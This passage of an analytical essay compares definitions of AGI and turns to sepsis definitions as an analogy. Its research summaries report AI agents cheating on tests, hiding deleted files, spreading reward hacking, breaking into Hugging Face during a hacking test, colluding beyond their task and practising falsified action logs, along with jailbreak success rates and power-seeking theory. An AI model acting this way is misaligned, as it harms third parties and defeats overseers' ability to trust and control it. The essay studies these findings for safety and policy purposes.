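Suppose a company builds an expert in everything and then removes all its dangerous abilities. Under the hazard definition, the system would no longer be AGI. This would be an odd way to describe a success, especially if the company's stated aim was to build safe AGI. Critch and Krueger avoid the problem by using two terms, "prepotent AI" and "misaligned prepotent AI". Only the second is unsurvivable by definition, so "survivable prepotent AI" is not a contradiction.

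Another difficulty is that a system's hazard can change even when the system does not. System B would become less dangerous if every hospital fixed the flaws it exploits. Anderljung and colleagues accept that frontier AI is "a dynamic category" and that models may leave it as society's defences improve. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* similarly allows the boundary to move as systems' tools, permissions and operating environments change.

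If assessors always assumed the same defences, such as the software that hospitals were using on 1 January 2026, a system's classification would be stable, but after ten years it would be a poor guide to the danger. They could instead update the assumptions every year and let systems move in and out of the category. That would suit a warning, which, like a flood warning, is meant to be temporary. It would be less suitable for a scientific milestone, because a system could count as AGI one year and not the next.

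### The five tests

The hazard definition differs from most existing uses of the term. It suits people who already think of AGI as the point where extreme risks begin. But if System A, an expert in nearly everything, turned out to be harmless, the definition would not count it as AGI, which would surprise most people.

A harm-based definition would also be hard to make exact, because assessors would have to agree on which harms count, how severe they must be and which defences to assume. Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe how concepts related to harm tend to widen to cover both milder cases and new kinds of case, and argue that "safety" in AI has widened in both ways. Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025), in *Risk of What?*, report growing pressure to look beyond physical harm to the ways AI can reinforce systemic harms. Anderljung and colleagues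 worry about "regulatory creep", where regulators gradually expand their list of dangerous capabilities. A short, explicit list of harms would help, though people would keep asking to add to it.

Defining AGI by the harm it could do isn't very fruitful for research. A program that hacks hospitals, an agent that copies itself and a chatbot that explains how to make nerve gas could all do severe harm, but understanding one might teach a researcher little about the others. Similarly, doctors need to know which poison a patient has swallowed before they can choose an antidote.

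The greatest strength of a harm-based definition is its practical usefulness, at least for deciding which systems need special care. Much of this advantage depends on defining AGI by hazard alone, since also requiring general capability would exclude Systems B and C again. Regulators would probably still need a proxy for hazard that they could measure in advance, as they did for frontier AI.

A definition of AGI based on potential harm has poor prospects for adoption. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, which defines a category of models by their danger, but "frontier" also means "leading", so a company can be proud to have a frontier model. Aguilera Briones points out that whoever sets the definition of AGI decides when people can say it has arrived, which can affect company valuations and regulation. A company that has raised money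 by promising to build AGI is unlikely to accept a definition that turns this into a promise to build something capable of severe harm.

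## The case for using several concepts instead of one

A legislator who wants a warning about dangerous AI and a researcher who wants to measure progress could use separate terms instead of arguing over the meaning of one. Some writers would keep "AGI" as the name of one kind of AI among several and give the dangerous kinds their own names. Others would stop treating AGI as a goal or a milestone.

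### Seven kinds of AI

Hendrycks and colleagues, who score AGI on ten mental abilities, define it alongside six other kinds of AI that they consider strategically important.

| Type | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Design and produce new, infectious and virulent germs that could cause a pandemic |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out complex hacking campaigns against targets such as power grids and financial systems |
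| Self-Sustaining AI | Run by itself indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence |
| AGI | Match or exceed the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult |
| Recursive AI | Do all the work of AI research without human input and create much more advanced AI |
| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed people's mental performance in virtually every field |
| Replacement AI | Do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people |

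They write that some of these types "can arrive before or after AGI". Pandemic AI could come first, because a system can design viruses without being able to remember the plot of a film, which their test for AGI requires. AGI could also come first, because it only has to match a well-educated adult, and most well-educated adults can't make a new virus. Superintelligence would presumably not come before AGI, because a system that far exceeded people at nearly everything should already match an educated adult.

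The list also separates intelligence from economic value. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent, so they don't use profit as a test of AGI.

Any definition that requires general capability excludes Systems B and C, but using several concepts gives them categories they might belong to. System B is Cyberwarfare AI if it can run a whole campaign against hospitals, not just exploit one flaw. System C already gathers resources, but it is Self-Sustaining AI only if it can also keep going indefinitely and resist attempts to shut it down.

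### Three skills for governments to watch

Earlier in 2025, Hendrycks had been more dismissive of the term "AGI". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on national security, calls it "not very useful" and advises governments to base policy on three capabilities instead: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research.

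One argument for using several concepts is that AI systems improve unevenly. In 2024, models could solve complex physics problems but couldn't reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Under some definitions, a system might threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it couldn't fold clothes or drive a car. A government that used such a definition and waited for AGI before acting would act too late.

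Separate concepts are also useful because different capabilities call for different responses. For virology, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends checking customers' identities and not publishing the weights of expert-level models, since anyone with the weights could run the models. For autonomous AI research, it describes rival countries deterring one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. Checking customers' identities would do little to stop a government from automating its own research.

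But the three capabilities leave out many risks. A poisoner could ask System A about chemistry, which the virology capability doesn't cover. System C doesn't excel at any of the three, but it might still escape control. Although the paper discusses runaway agents elsewhere, a regulator who tested only for its three capabilities could miss one.

### AGI as a goal and as a milestone

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the idea of AGI makes six traps in AI research worse. One is the "illusion of consensus" about what AGI means, and the others are:

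- **Supercharging bad science:** researchers pursue such a vague goal that nobody can say what result would count against their claims.
- **Presuming value-neutrality:** they treat political or ethical choices as purely technical.
- **Goal lottery:** they adopt a goal because of money, luck or fashion, whatever its merits.
- **Generality debt:** they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
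- **Normalized exclusion:** they leave experts from other fields, and the people AI will affect, out of the choice of goals.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to let more people help choose them. They admit that a better definition of AGI might avoid the traps they describe. But they think AGI usually appeals to people as a goal because they want one grand vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the term is now so hyped that careful definitions won't be enough.

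This argument is stronger against organising a whole field around AGI than against measuring AGI. The ten-ability score, for instance, has a clear standard for failure, so it avoids much of the vagueness that can lead to bad science. For researchers who want a single goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, which is vaguer than most definitions of AGI.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, object to treating AGI as a milestone. In AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, they contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapons, which unmistakably worked and changed world politics at once. They expect AGI's arrival to be neither unmistakable nor immediately transformative, so a government could not decide what to do based on a company's announcement that it had built AGI.

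They divide definitions of AGI into three groups and find a serious fault in each. Like Morris and colleagues, they object that nobody can apply a definition based on AI's effects until companies have put the system to use. The second group requires humanlike understanding, which testers can't observe directly. The third relies on test scores, which developers can aim for without making the system useful.

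Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change the world. They argue that even a very capable AI can remain a tool, because its power depends on what people allow it to do. This argument seems too simple for System C, which obtains money and accounts that nobody gave it. Some capabilities, such as hacking, let an AI gain power without permission.

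Their essay still supports using several concepts. They doubt that AI will improve itself at explosive speed, but they acknowledge that they could be wrong and want an early warning. They add that AGI could arrive long before such self-improvement or long after it. Hendrycks and colleagues take explosive self-improvement more seriously, and they also define it separately from AGI. People who disagree about how dangerous self-improvement will become can therefore agree that it needs its own test.

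### Replacing the word

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, talks about "powerful AI" and a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January 2026 he warned that it might be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he expected it within a year or two.

*Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, a short summary of his essay, lists five properties of "powerful AI": it is smarter than top humans in most fields, acts autonomously for long periods, uses digital tools, coordinates many copies of itself, and works much faster than people. Replacing "AGI" with "powerful AI" doesn't separate the ideas involved, because the new term combines even more conditions than the autonomy definition of AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan object that Amodei mixes what a system can do with what people let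 it do, such as ordering materials.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, separates some of these capabilities. Its milestones include a "superhuman AI researcher" and a "superhuman coder", which can do any programming task as well as an AI company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. These milestones are useful for forecasting when AI will automate its own development, but less useful for assessing biological risks.

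In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, propose another replacement. They argue that not even humans are general. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player of all time, but computers beat him easily, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that no brain has unlimited time, memory or data.

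Proponents of superhuman adaptable intelligence define it as the ability to learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns. They expect specialised systems to do best, and would use one AI to predict how proteins fold and another to fold laundry.

Much of what Goldfeder and colleagues object to in AGI is the word "general". They would have much less to object to if Hendrycks and colleagues renamed their concept "human-range AI", even if every task in the test stayed the same. The concept that Goldfeder and colleagues propose instead requires somebody to decide which tasks are useful, and they leave that decision to others. It is also hardly narrower than AGI, since it requires a system to be able to learn anything people can do.

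Measuring how fast a system learns could improve the lists of dangerous skills. A system that knows no virology when tested could become an expert within days if it learns quickly.

### A way to compare definitions

Aguilera Briones offers a framework for judging definitions of AGI instead of another definition. It rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria. These are the results for five approaches.

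| Definition | Can people test it? | Does it require breadth? | Is it clear about autonomy? | Is the standard of comparison clear? | Is it stable over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
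| Efficiency at learning new skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The framework also records who wrote the definition, who decides whether a system meets it, who benefits from that decision, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who can change the rules. Aguilera Briones does not combine the ratings into a total, because a definition can be technically excellent while the company it applies to controls every decision about it.

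Aguilera Briones tested the definitions on the claim that AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the loosest definition could support the claim. The systems rated as "Emerging" under *Levels of AGI* and didn't qualify as AGI under the last two definitions in the table. Without evidence about jobs, it was unclear whether they met the charter's definition. Those systems are now out of date, but the test shows how someone can name a demanding standard, the well-educated adult, and then apply an easy one.

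Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the rating, and acknowledges that nobody knows whether other people would give the same ratings. The criteria are designed for reaching a public verdict on whether a system is AGI, and Aguilera Briones notes that forecasting, early warning or sharing a vocabulary would call for different weights. For example, an early warning should tolerate some false alarms. Pandemic AI would rate badly on breadth, but a warning about germs doesn't need breadth. This is a good argument for using different concepts for different purposes.

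### Problems with having several terms

People can unite around one term more easily than around several. The name "AGI" helped bring scattered researchers together, and it would be harder to organize a protest against Recursive AI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves accept that strong agreement on one goal may be crucial for collective action, as with climate change. But campaigners and lawmakers needn't use the same words, just as people campaign against "drugs" while the law lists particular substances.

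A longer list of concepts gives legislators more to define, and the new concepts need thresholds too, such as how good an expert virologist is and how sophisticated a cyberattack must be. Recursive AI must work "without human input", so an AI would not qualify if people still did 5% of the work in a laboratory, even if it did the rest almost instantly. If the steps have to happen one after another, research there could still go up to 20 times faster than before. A government would surely want a warning before people stopped doing the last 5%.

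Splitting the concept makes the choices easier, though it doesn't remove this problem. Virologists can help decide what counts as dangerous skill in virology without first agreeing on what intelligence is. Their tests would still have to cover more than written questions, since Pandemic AI has to be able to produce germs as well as describe them.

More tests also bring more false alarms. If each of three independent tests wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, about 14% of them will fail at least one (1 − 0.95³). That could be a serious burden if every failure brought the same restrictions. The burden would be smaller if failing the virology test led only to precautions about virology.

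A harder problem is that a list covers only the dangers somebody has thought of. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself warns of future weapons "beyond today's foresight". A very broad and capable system might be able to build one, and its breadth could be the only warning sign. This is a reason to keep measuring general capability alongside testing for particular dangers.

People may also keep using the term "AGI" regardless of what specialists prefer. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that companies that have promised AGI have enormous incentives to announce it. The seven-type list allows for this because it still includes AGI, while the proposal to drop the term depends on persuading people who profit from it.

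### How several concepts do on the five tests

Using "AGI" only for general capability would preserve most of its existing use, although people who use it to mean a dangerous machine would need another term. Dropping "AGI" altogether would leave no familiar word for a machine that can do roughly what people can.

The separate concepts are not yet exact, and assessors could easily disagree about what counts as "markedly more advanced" or "highly sophisticated". But two assessors could disagree about Cyberwarfare AI and still agree about AGI, so a dispute over one threshold need not delay everything else.

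Using several concepts is better for research than defining AGI by hazard. Researchers who know that a system is Pandemic AI know something specific about it, and they can measure how many AGI systems are also Pandemic AI because neither definition includes the other. The extra terms would add less if general capability nearly always brought the same dangers, because several of the types would then cover mostly the same systems.

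Separate concepts are the most practical choice for known dangers, because each can have its own threshold and precautions. They work less well for dangers nobody has listed.

Specialists will probably adopt at least some of these terms, because they already test separately for skills such as hacking and virology. The public probably won't learn seven names, but regulators can use them anyway.

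## Whether autonomy and danger come with general capability

The choice between the capability, autonomy and hazard definitions matters less if highly capable systems can nearly always work alone and do severe harm. People disagree about whether they can. The disagreement is partly theoretical and partly about things researchers can measure: whether more capable systems can do longer jobs without help, whether they have dangerous skills, and whether they misbehave more often.

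### What the theory predicts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the two best-known arguments in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis, which Müller and Cannon discuss, is that a system with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, such as curing malaria or counting the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis is only about what is possible, so we can't infer from it which goals a company's training methods are likely to produce.

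In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro described instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. A system researching malaria and a system counting grains of sand would both get further with more money and computing power, and neither could finish if somebody switched it off.

These two ideas have different implications for the definition of AGI. If capability doesn't determine goals, we can't infer from a high capability score that a system will do harm. But if nearly every goal gives a system some reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, a capable system with long-term goals may be dangerous whatever those goals are. On this view, which Aguirre shares, danger comes from capability and autonomy together. The argument doesn't apply to System A, the expert question-answerer, as long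 as it stops after each answer.

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized instrumental convergence in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. An optimal agent chooses the actions that bring the most reward over time. A state's "power" is roughly how much reward an optimal agent could collect starting from that state, averaged over many possible reward functions. States that leave more options open tend to have more power.

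Suppose an agent can switch itself off permanently, which is one final state, or stay on and choose among nine others. If we draw the reward for each of the ten states at random from the same distribution, and no two are equal, each state is equally likely to be the best, so switching off is the best choice only one time in ten. With *n* other final states, the chance that an optimal agent stays on is *n/(n + 1)*.

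Turner and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose one action leaves open a copy of every option that a second action does, plus others. Under certain conditions, for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of distributing those rewards among the states favour the first action as favour the second.

This result is based on counting possible goals, but developers don't choose goals at random. If training made the "off" state the most rewarding, an optimal agent would switch itself off however many other states it could reach. Real models are not optimal either, although Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to many kinds of non-optimal decision-maker. "Power" here means having options, and the proofs don't include people, so they can't show that an agent would take power away from them. The proofs give a reason to expect trouble from capable agents with badly chosen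 goals, but not an estimate of how many real systems will have such goals.

### Longer jobs without help

The best-known evidence on autonomy comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. Testers give an agent tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measure or estimate how long each takes a skilled person. They then fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

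In March 2025 the leading horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached as much as 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025 the doubling time was around seven months. If the newer rate continued, models would reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time human work, about nine months after November 2026. An autonomy threshold of a month may therefore be less demanding than it sounds, at least for software.

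A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, and METR warns that it is not the length of time the agent can act autonomously. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems also count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one thousand-hour task. So we can't infer from a 27-hour horizon what an agent would do if its owner left it running for a month.

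METR's results are still good evidence about autonomy, because nobody helps the agent during the task. Small errors add up over a long job, so an agent that succeeds must either make very few mistakes or notice and repair them. METR wraps each model in software that gives it tools and keeps it working, much like the short program around System A. The results therefore show what a model can do once somebody has turned it into an agent.

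The measurements have weaknesses. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026). A 50% horizon also doesn't show how uneven a model's ability is. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed at another third.

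Progress outside software and mathematics is less clear. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on its own everyday work. None met the standard it expects of employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Epoch AI had also found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily train models to improve because a computer can check the answers.

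Autonomy has risen with capability in software. But the leading companies train their models to work as agents, so the two may be rising together because developers want both. To find out, researchers could compare two models of equal general ability, one trained only to answer questions and the other trained as an agent, by running them in the same software on long jobs in many fields. If they did about equally well, the ability to work alone would come with general capability, and the autonomy definition would add little to the capability definition. If the model trained only to answer questions kept losing track of its work, autonomy would be a separate ability.

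### Dangerous skills

Dangerous skills don't require generality, as System B and the drug-discovery program show. It is harder to tell whether a sufficiently general system must have such skills.

In April 2026 Anthropic released a general model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence that June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws, which is a different skill, was unclear.

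The review supports the idea that a dangerous skill can come with a broad model, without anyone building a separate hacking program. It doesn't show that hacking rises in step with general ability, because "seven months ahead" measures hacking against time, not against the model's other skills. Mythos may have been equally far ahead in mathematics and writing, or its hacking may have improved faster than they did.

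Hacking may be unusually hard to separate from general ability, because a good programmer and an attacker both have to see how code can go wrong. Knowledge of how to make a particular poison looks easier to leave out, since a system could presumably be an excellent lawyer, translator and engineer without it.

Companies can also leave a skill in the model and restrict access to it. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. These safeguards count in the product's favour if we apply a hazard definition to the product, but make no difference if we apply it to the underlying model.

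Safeguards of this kind reduce misuse but don't rule it out. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, lists a 1.4% chance that a single attempt to get forbidden help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra will succeed. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.986⁵⁰). In practice attempts are not independent, and a success may not yield anything useful.

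A developer could test whether a harmless System A is possible by training two models the same way, but leaving material on one dangerous subject out of the second model's training data. If the second model matched the first on everything else, and still lacked skill in that subject after a determined user had tried to retrain it cheaply, then general capability would not require that skill. The developer would have to repeat the experiment for each skill, because general capability might require skill in hacking but not in virology.

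### Do more capable models misbehave more?

Burnell and colleagues separate a system's disposition, or what it tends to do, from its ability. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks, compared the two across dozens of language models. Ren and colleagues combined each model's results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then calculated how strongly results on safety tests correlated with that score. Many correlated strongly, but not always in the same direction. More capable models did better on a test of truthfulness, for example, but also knew more that would be useful for making weapons. Ren and colleagues worried that companies could present ordinary capability gains as safety gains.

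Most of those tests asked models questions. Researchers have since observed what models do when they can act, with mixed results. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which models had to win at chess against a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, while the earlier o1-preview tried to in 36%.

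The latest comparison looks quite different. Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and recorded how often they cheated. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) is the source of this example and several of the figures below.

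| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | Google DeepMind | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

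GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability into one scale, yet Fable cheated about five times as often (4.1% against 0.8%). These rates are low and uncertain, so they may not show that equally capable models behave differently. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same cheating rate as Fable, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. With 125 independent runs of each model, the gap between Astra and Fable would be less than two standard errors, which chance could plausibly explain. With 1,000 runs of each, the same gap would be nearly five standard errors.

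Chance can't explain the gap between cheating rates of 0.8% and 62.8%. The two models at the top of the capability index were among the least likely to cheat, so misbehaviour doesn't simply increase with capability. This doesn't show that capability makes models honest, because the seven lowest cheating rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which may have trained them differently. Faisal also cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously, which suggests that training matters a good deal.

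A hazard definition would not capture these differences, because *H(x)* depends only on what a system can do. Someone who wants to use the term "AGI" to warn people about badly behaved machines would also need to include a measure of disposition in the definition.

Including risk-relevant properties in the definition of AGI would be difficult, because the same model behaves differently in different settings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

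Instructions also affect how often models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. Telling the models not to cheat, with a list of forbidden actions and a warning that cheats would fail, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after being warned.

Cheating also distorts measurements of capability. When given no warning, the models in that study passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. If evaluators don't check for cheating, a dishonest model will look more capable than it is, and capability and misbehaviour will seem to rise together even if they don't. METR has people review suspicious runs for this reason.

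The best test would compare several models from one company, trained by the same methods but different in ability, over thousands of runs each in the same situations where they could gain by cheating. Testers should record how often each model cheated and how bad each cheat was, because a stronger model might cheat less often than a weaker one but do more damage when it does.

### Agents that broke into real systems

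In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test that requires each agent to break into a piece of software using one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records, and they describe what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

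The trouble began with impossible tasks. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw, and agents assigned those targets started looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the codes that would prove success. But they expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained the codes, and their search for information about the software led them to Hugging Face. OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have passed with the codes they already had.

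The agents had no permission to enter Hugging Face, and their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw. Under a definition of autonomy based on permission, they would have rated low when the test began. But they kept a joint project going for several days, so a definition based on ability fits what happened more closely.

The records also show that agents were willing to join the attack because it might help the others, even though they wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, over 90% took part. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board, so this rate doesn't apply to the model as a whole. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a research prototype not intended for release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public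 model, with its usual filters against hacking switched off for the test.

Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. They could not rule out that it had misled them about the behaviour of agents like itself. They also did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models had permission to attack targets they took to be imaginary. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that the targets were real and carried on recklessly.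 It found no attempt at concealment. The agents in the OpenAI test, by contrast, had knowingly gone beyond their task, and some had practised falsifying the records of their actions.

These incidents are strong evidence that some current systems can do harm without anyone intending it. We can't tell from them whether more capable systems are more likely to cause such harm, because evaluators did not run weaker models under the same conditions.

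They also raise a problem for all three definitions, because *G(x)*, *A(x)* and *H(x)* each describe a single system. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together achieved things that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. Some ran experiments to get results that would help the rest, even though this was likely to ruin their own chance of passing. An evaluator who tested one agent by itself might have correctly reported that it fell below the hazard threshold and still learned very little about what 700 of them could do together.

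## What happened when other sciences put harm into a definition or took it out

Doctors, ecologists and public health officials have all argued about whether a definition should include harm. In 2016 doctors added life-threatening damage to the definition of sepsis. The US government calls a foreign plant or animal "invasive" only if it does harm or is likely to, while many ecologists judge by how far it spreads. In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) dropped a reference to mass deaths from its description of a flu pandemic, just as a new flu was spreading. The European Union defines nanomaterials by the size of their particles and covers their dangers in other rules.

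### Sepsis

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues. Under the first agreed definition, from 1991, a patient had sepsis if an infection had set off at least two of four signs: a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C, a heart rate above 90 beats a minute, fast breathing, and an abnormal white blood cell count. If the patient's organs were also failing, it was "severe sepsis". A second group of experts lengthened the list in 2001 but kept the basic idea. Flu often causes a fever and a fast pulse, so many people who recovered at home in a week would have had sepsis by these criteria.

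The current definition of sepsis is "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016), a group of 19 specialists, published it in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* after two societies of intensive-care doctors asked them to revise the old definition.

They complained that many hospital patients show at least two of the four signs without ever having an infection or coming to any harm, and that the signs also missed some very sick people. In Australia and New Zealand, one in eight intensive-care patients with an infection and new organ failure had fewer than two of the signs, so they did not officially have sepsis.

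Doctors already called the harmful cases "severe sepsis". Singer and colleagues redefined "sepsis" to mean roughly the same thing and dropped "severe sepsis" as redundant. This is a little like giving up "dangerous AGI" and calling a system AGI only if it is dangerous.

No test can detect a "dysregulated host response", so doctors also needed criteria they could measure. The group chose a score called SOFA, which rates six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4 (failing badly). A patient with an infection has sepsis if the total rises by at least 2 points. Mild confusion and a slightly low platelet count would together be enough. About 10% of hospital patients with a suspected infection and a score of 2 or more died. The death rate for a major type of heart attack, which is widely regarded as life-threatening, was 8.1%.

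Seymour, Liu and colleagues (2016) present the evidence for the score in *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis*. They examined the records of 1.3 million visits to 12 hospitals in Pennsylvania and counted an infection as suspected if doctors had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. 148,907 visits met this criterion, and in 6,347 of those, about 4%, the patient died in hospital.

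Seymour and colleagues then checked how well different scores separated the patients who died from those who lived. Their main measure was the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who lived, with ties counting as half. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

| Score | Intensive care | Elsewhere in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The four older signs | 0.64 | 0.76 |
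| SOFA | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Quick SOFA | 0.66 | 0.81 |

Quick SOFA uses only three signs a doctor can check at the bedside: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. The group meant it as a prompt to examine the patient more closely, not as a definition.

SOFA did clearly better than the older signs in intensive care, but only slightly better elsewhere. The review *Sepsis* describes a later study that supports the intensive-care result, with scores of 0.753 for SOFA and 0.589 for the older signs among about 180,000 intensive-care patients in Australia and New Zealand.

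The cut-off of 2 points is much cruder than the full score. In intensive care, 98% of the patients who died had at least 2 points, but so did about 90% of those who survived. Outside intensive care, 68% of the patients who died reached the cut-off, as did about a third of the survivors. A definition based on danger still missed many deaths and gave many false alarms, even with all this data.

In *Clinical Criteria to Identify Patients With Sepsis* (2016), Anil Makam and Oanh Nguyen, two doctors in Texas, suggested that the comparison might also be unfair, because doctors at the time used the older signs to decide whom to treat urgently. If the treatment worked, fewer of those patients would have died, and the signs would have looked like poor predictors of death because doctors had acted on them. Christopher Seymour and Derek Angus replied in the same exchange of letters that the hospitals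 had no uniform policy of using the signs this way, and that more than half of the patients were outside the emergency department when their infections began. Their reply makes the problem smaller but probably doesn't remove it. Anyone who tests a definition of dangerous AI against later harm will have the same difficulty, because companies will presumably put the strongest safeguards on the systems they think are dangerous.

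*Impact of different consensus definition criteria on sepsis diagnosis in a cohort* found that SOFA isn't specific to sepsis. The score predicted death even better in patients who had no infection. It measures how ill somebody is, whatever the cause, so it is useful for deciding who needs urgent care but less useful for finding out what sepsis is.

### The worry about waiting for organs to fail

The new definition left doctors without a name for an infection that is worsening but hasn't yet damaged any organs. In *Raising concerns about the Sepsis-3 definitions*, Sartelli, Kluger and colleagues (2018) thought this was dangerous. They belonged to a group of 76 experts from 50 countries, many of them surgeons, who wanted to identify patients before they needed intensive care. In a study of 1,898 patients with complicated abdominal infections, those whose first operation or drainage came late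 were more likely to die.

Singer and colleagues had anticipated this objection and wrote that doctors should not put off investigating or treating an infection because a patient fell short of the criteria. In principle this answers the objection, since a doctor can treat someone who doesn't have sepsis yet. But busy people use definitions as instructions. *Sepsis Definitions*, an article published the following year, even describes quick SOFA as the way to detect sepsis under the new definition, although the designers of quick SOFA had said that it shouldn't be used that way.

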